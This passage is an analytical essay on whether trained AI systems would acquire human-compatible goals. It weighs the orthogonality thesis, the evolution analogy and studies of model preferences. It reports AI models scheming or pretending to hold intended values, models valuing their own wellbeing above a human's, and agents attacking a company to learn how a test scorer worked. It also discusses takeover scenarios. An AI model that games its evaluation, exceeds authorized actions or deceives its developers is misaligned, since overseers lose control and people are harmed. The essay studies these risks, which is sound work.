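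They explain it in the book's online supplement, on a page about why training may not give an AI the goal its developers intended. An AI trained to paint your barn red might come to like moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks from you, or seeing bright colours. Most likely it would acquire many such preferences. Any of these would get the barn painted, but if the AI became much smarter and could change its surroundings, the same preferences might lead it to do something else entirely.

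Their main evidence is human evolution, which in a sense trained people to reproduce. When sperm and egg banks gave people the chance to have hundreds of offspring, most weren't interested. In an informal online poll, Yudkowsky and Soares offered people a deal in which, for $1, a million children would each be born with one of their chromosomes. Humans have 46 chromosomes, so in genetic terms this is worth about

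1,000,000 / 46 ≈ 21,739 children

About 49% of more than 1,500 respondents said no. Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers not to take the poll too seriously, because his followers are not a representative sample and the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

The example shows that a powerful selection process can produce agents that want something other than what it selected for, but that what they want isn't arbitrary. Most people who would refuse the deal still care about sex, friends and the children they know, which are all closely related to reproduction. The preferences in the barn example are similarly related to the training, and one of them is about people. So a trained AI seems much more likely than Sia to have goals that depend on humans in some way. It is less clear whether those humans would survive, because an AI that wanted approving looks might find a better source of them than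 the barn's owner.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the book relies on an analogy with evolution instead of a testable theory. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, thinks the book's claim that doom is inevitable rests on a counting argument, and compares it to the creationist argument that a protein could not have evolved because it is so unlikely to assemble by chance. That argument overlooks that evolution modifies things that already work. The human proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96% similar. AI developers also build on what already exists, including human data and earlier systems.

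Gyges quotes an older statement of the orthogonality thesis, according to which a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" wouldn't do anything worthwhile with the galaxy. This is reasonable for Sia, but it applies to a trained machine only if training is something like a random draw. Gyges's objection is weaker against the barn example, which describes how training might produce the wrong goals. It applies again when Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people wouldn't be the AI's favourite things out of everything it could make. That step depends on how closely the AI's preferences resemble ours, and they can't infer this from the number of things it could make.

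Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks an AI's values might closely resemble human values. Yudkowsky's examples of how fragile values are leave out a whole component, such as boredom. Grace compares this to saying that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but programs that have learned from photographs of faces almost never do. People's values also differ, so an AI could miss the intended values somewhat and still be no worse than an ordinary human with the same power. She makes an exception for a machine that only pretends to have the values its developers wanted.

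But a face generator produces faces like the ones it learned from, whereas a superintelligence would search for whatever scored highest. Belrose and Pope give an example of such a search, though they use it to make a different point. A hospital's planning system generates many plans for an operation, and a network that has learned to recognize plans likely to lead to a lawsuit picks the one it rates least risky. If the system considers enough plans, it will tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They note that the system doesn't blackmail anyone or seize the server, which is a fair point against the idea that any learned objective leads to scheming, but the patient still doesn't get the operation.

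### Asking models what they prefer

Researchers have also tried to measure what trained models want. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in text. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, since a model may favour whichever comes first. They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices, and gave each outcome x a bell curve with mean μ_x and variance σ_x². The chance that the model prefers x to y is

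P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 2 and 1 and each variance is 1/2, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

If the models' choices were arbitrary, no set of utilities would fit them well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models became larger and more capable. Larger models were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the pattern that keeps Omohundro's driver going in circles. Their utility for an uncertain outcome also came closer to the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

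To compare the value of different lives, the researchers varied the number of people an outcome would save and fitted a curve

U(N) = a log N + b

to each group, where N is the number of people. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

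These comparisons are shakier than the general finding that the choices are fairly consistent. A model that has to choose one option can't say that two lives are worth the same. The logarithm can also turn a slight preference into a dramatic ratio. If two groups have the same a but different values of b, one life in the first group is worth

exp((b_1 − b_2) / a)

lives in the second. Suppose that a is 0.1, the gap between the two values of b is 0.23 and the two variances add up to 1. The model then chooses the first group only 59% of the time when the numbers of people are equal, but the formula values one life in that group as much as ten in the other. A small effect of wording could produce a gap of that size. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), found that models' answers to questions about values can change a great deal with the format of the question.

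Later in 2025 the blogger Arctotherium repeated the comparison of lives on newer models. Most still valued some groups far more than others, while xAI's Grok 4 Fast came close to treating them equally. The replication shows that the pattern isn't peculiar to GPT-4o, but it used the same kind of forced choice, so the objections to that method still apply.

In their answers, these models generally prefer outcomes in which more people live, so their preferences clearly depend on human welfare and give it positive weight. This is very different from indifference to people. It leaves open whether a superintelligence would act on the same preferences, whether they would survive further training, and whether it would put people first when the matter in their bodies would be more useful for its other goals. A scheming model could give the same answers. The logarithmic curve also only summarizes choices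 about saving lives. It doesn't show that a model would accept diminishing returns on everything else it wanted, which is the property that would lead it to share resources with people.

### Doubts about a single utility function

The cyberneticist Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that no intelligent system in the real world could maximize a single utility function. Animals have a great many separate mechanisms for telling good from bad. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry, and pain makes it pull away from a thorn, but nothing adds these signals up into one number. He thinks that judging every possibility by a single number would be impossible anyway. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has

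30^60 ≈ 4 × 10^88

possible sequences of moves, and there are 10^2000 ways to write 500 words with a vocabulary of 10,000. A mind has to ignore nearly all the possibilities, and Heylighen thinks that its values determine which ones it considers.

Language models learn what is relevant from human writing, and he says they also absorb human values from it. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly produce something like "morally wrong". He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to such models, and that the argument for instrumental convergence fails because no realistic utility function is computable. He adds that these models have no drive to survive or dominate because they didn't evolve by competing for resources.

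This is a good reason not to treat a language model's values as a random draw, but it is a weaker objection to the idea of a single goal. Chess programs search only a tiny fraction of the possible games, yet they beat every human while pursuing only a win. Omohundro's argument doesn't need an evolved drive either, since his chess robot protects itself only because it can't play when it is off. In its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face that July, during a test of their hacking skills. The report said the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scorer worked. The incident shows that trained agents can adopt harmful means that nobody authorized, but it isn't evidence about random goals, because the agents were deliberately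 trained and were working on a task that people had set.

Some forum writers have proposed that an AI's utility function depends on its context, so it might want paperclips in one situation and something else in the next. Such a function can be written U(s, c), where s is a state of the world and c is the context in which the agent evaluates it. An agent like this might start to take over the world and lose interest halfway. Supporters argue that there are far more of these functions than fixed ones. With two possible utilities, ten states and three contexts, there are 2^10 = 1,024 fixed utility functions and 2^30, or about a billion, that can vary with context.

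This is another counting argument, so it has the same weakness as the one about schemers. A better argument for the same conclusion is that such systems would be useful. Grace imagines a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules. It would never look for a new way to keep the house tidy, or try to become more consistent. Companies might prefer such a machine if those that maximize a utility function are hard to control.

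However, an agent that foresaw such a change in its goals would have reason to prevent it, as Omohundro's chess robot does. Changeable goals could also be dangerous if a single bad context is enough to do permanent harm. If each context had an independent 1% chance of leading a very powerful agent to wipe people out, the chance that this would happen within 100 contexts would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

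Belrose and Pope go further and doubt that there is any true goal underneath an AI's behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at little black dots. In a pond where nearly all the dots are flies, both aims feed the frog equally well. Belrose and Pope think that an AI likewise only has to behave well in the situations it is likely to meet to be "aimed at the right things". This would be reassuring if those situations stayed the same. But a superintelligence could create very different ones, and its behaviour in them would matter a great deal, whether or not we said it had a goal.

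*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum essay from April 2026, accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer could exist but doubts that it would outcompete its rivals. It would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip as its understanding of physics improved, and to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would have to do neither. The essay therefore predicts that the winners would pursue more intelligence as a final goal, much as human curiosity about the next valley grew into an interest in the whole universe.

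One reply is that this never contradicted the orthogonality thesis. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky states the strong form as the claim that an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. For example, if aliens paid us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of them. Neither this version nor Bostrom's specifies which goals would survive a competition.

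The essay concedes that a paperclip maximizer could put off making paperclips and first seek knowledge and computing power, as its rivals would. Keeping its goal might then put it at little disadvantage. It could also win early and shut out all its rivals, which the essay calls the strongest objection to its view. The essay answers that an AI without rivals would still need to become more intelligent to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee. But a paperclip maximizer could do all of that in order to make paperclips.

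Even if the essay is right, people don't benefit. As the essay says, "no love for humans follows". Selection would make the range of goals much narrower than a random draw would, but it would concentrate them on intelligence, and a machine that wanted more intelligence would have a use for the matter people are made of.
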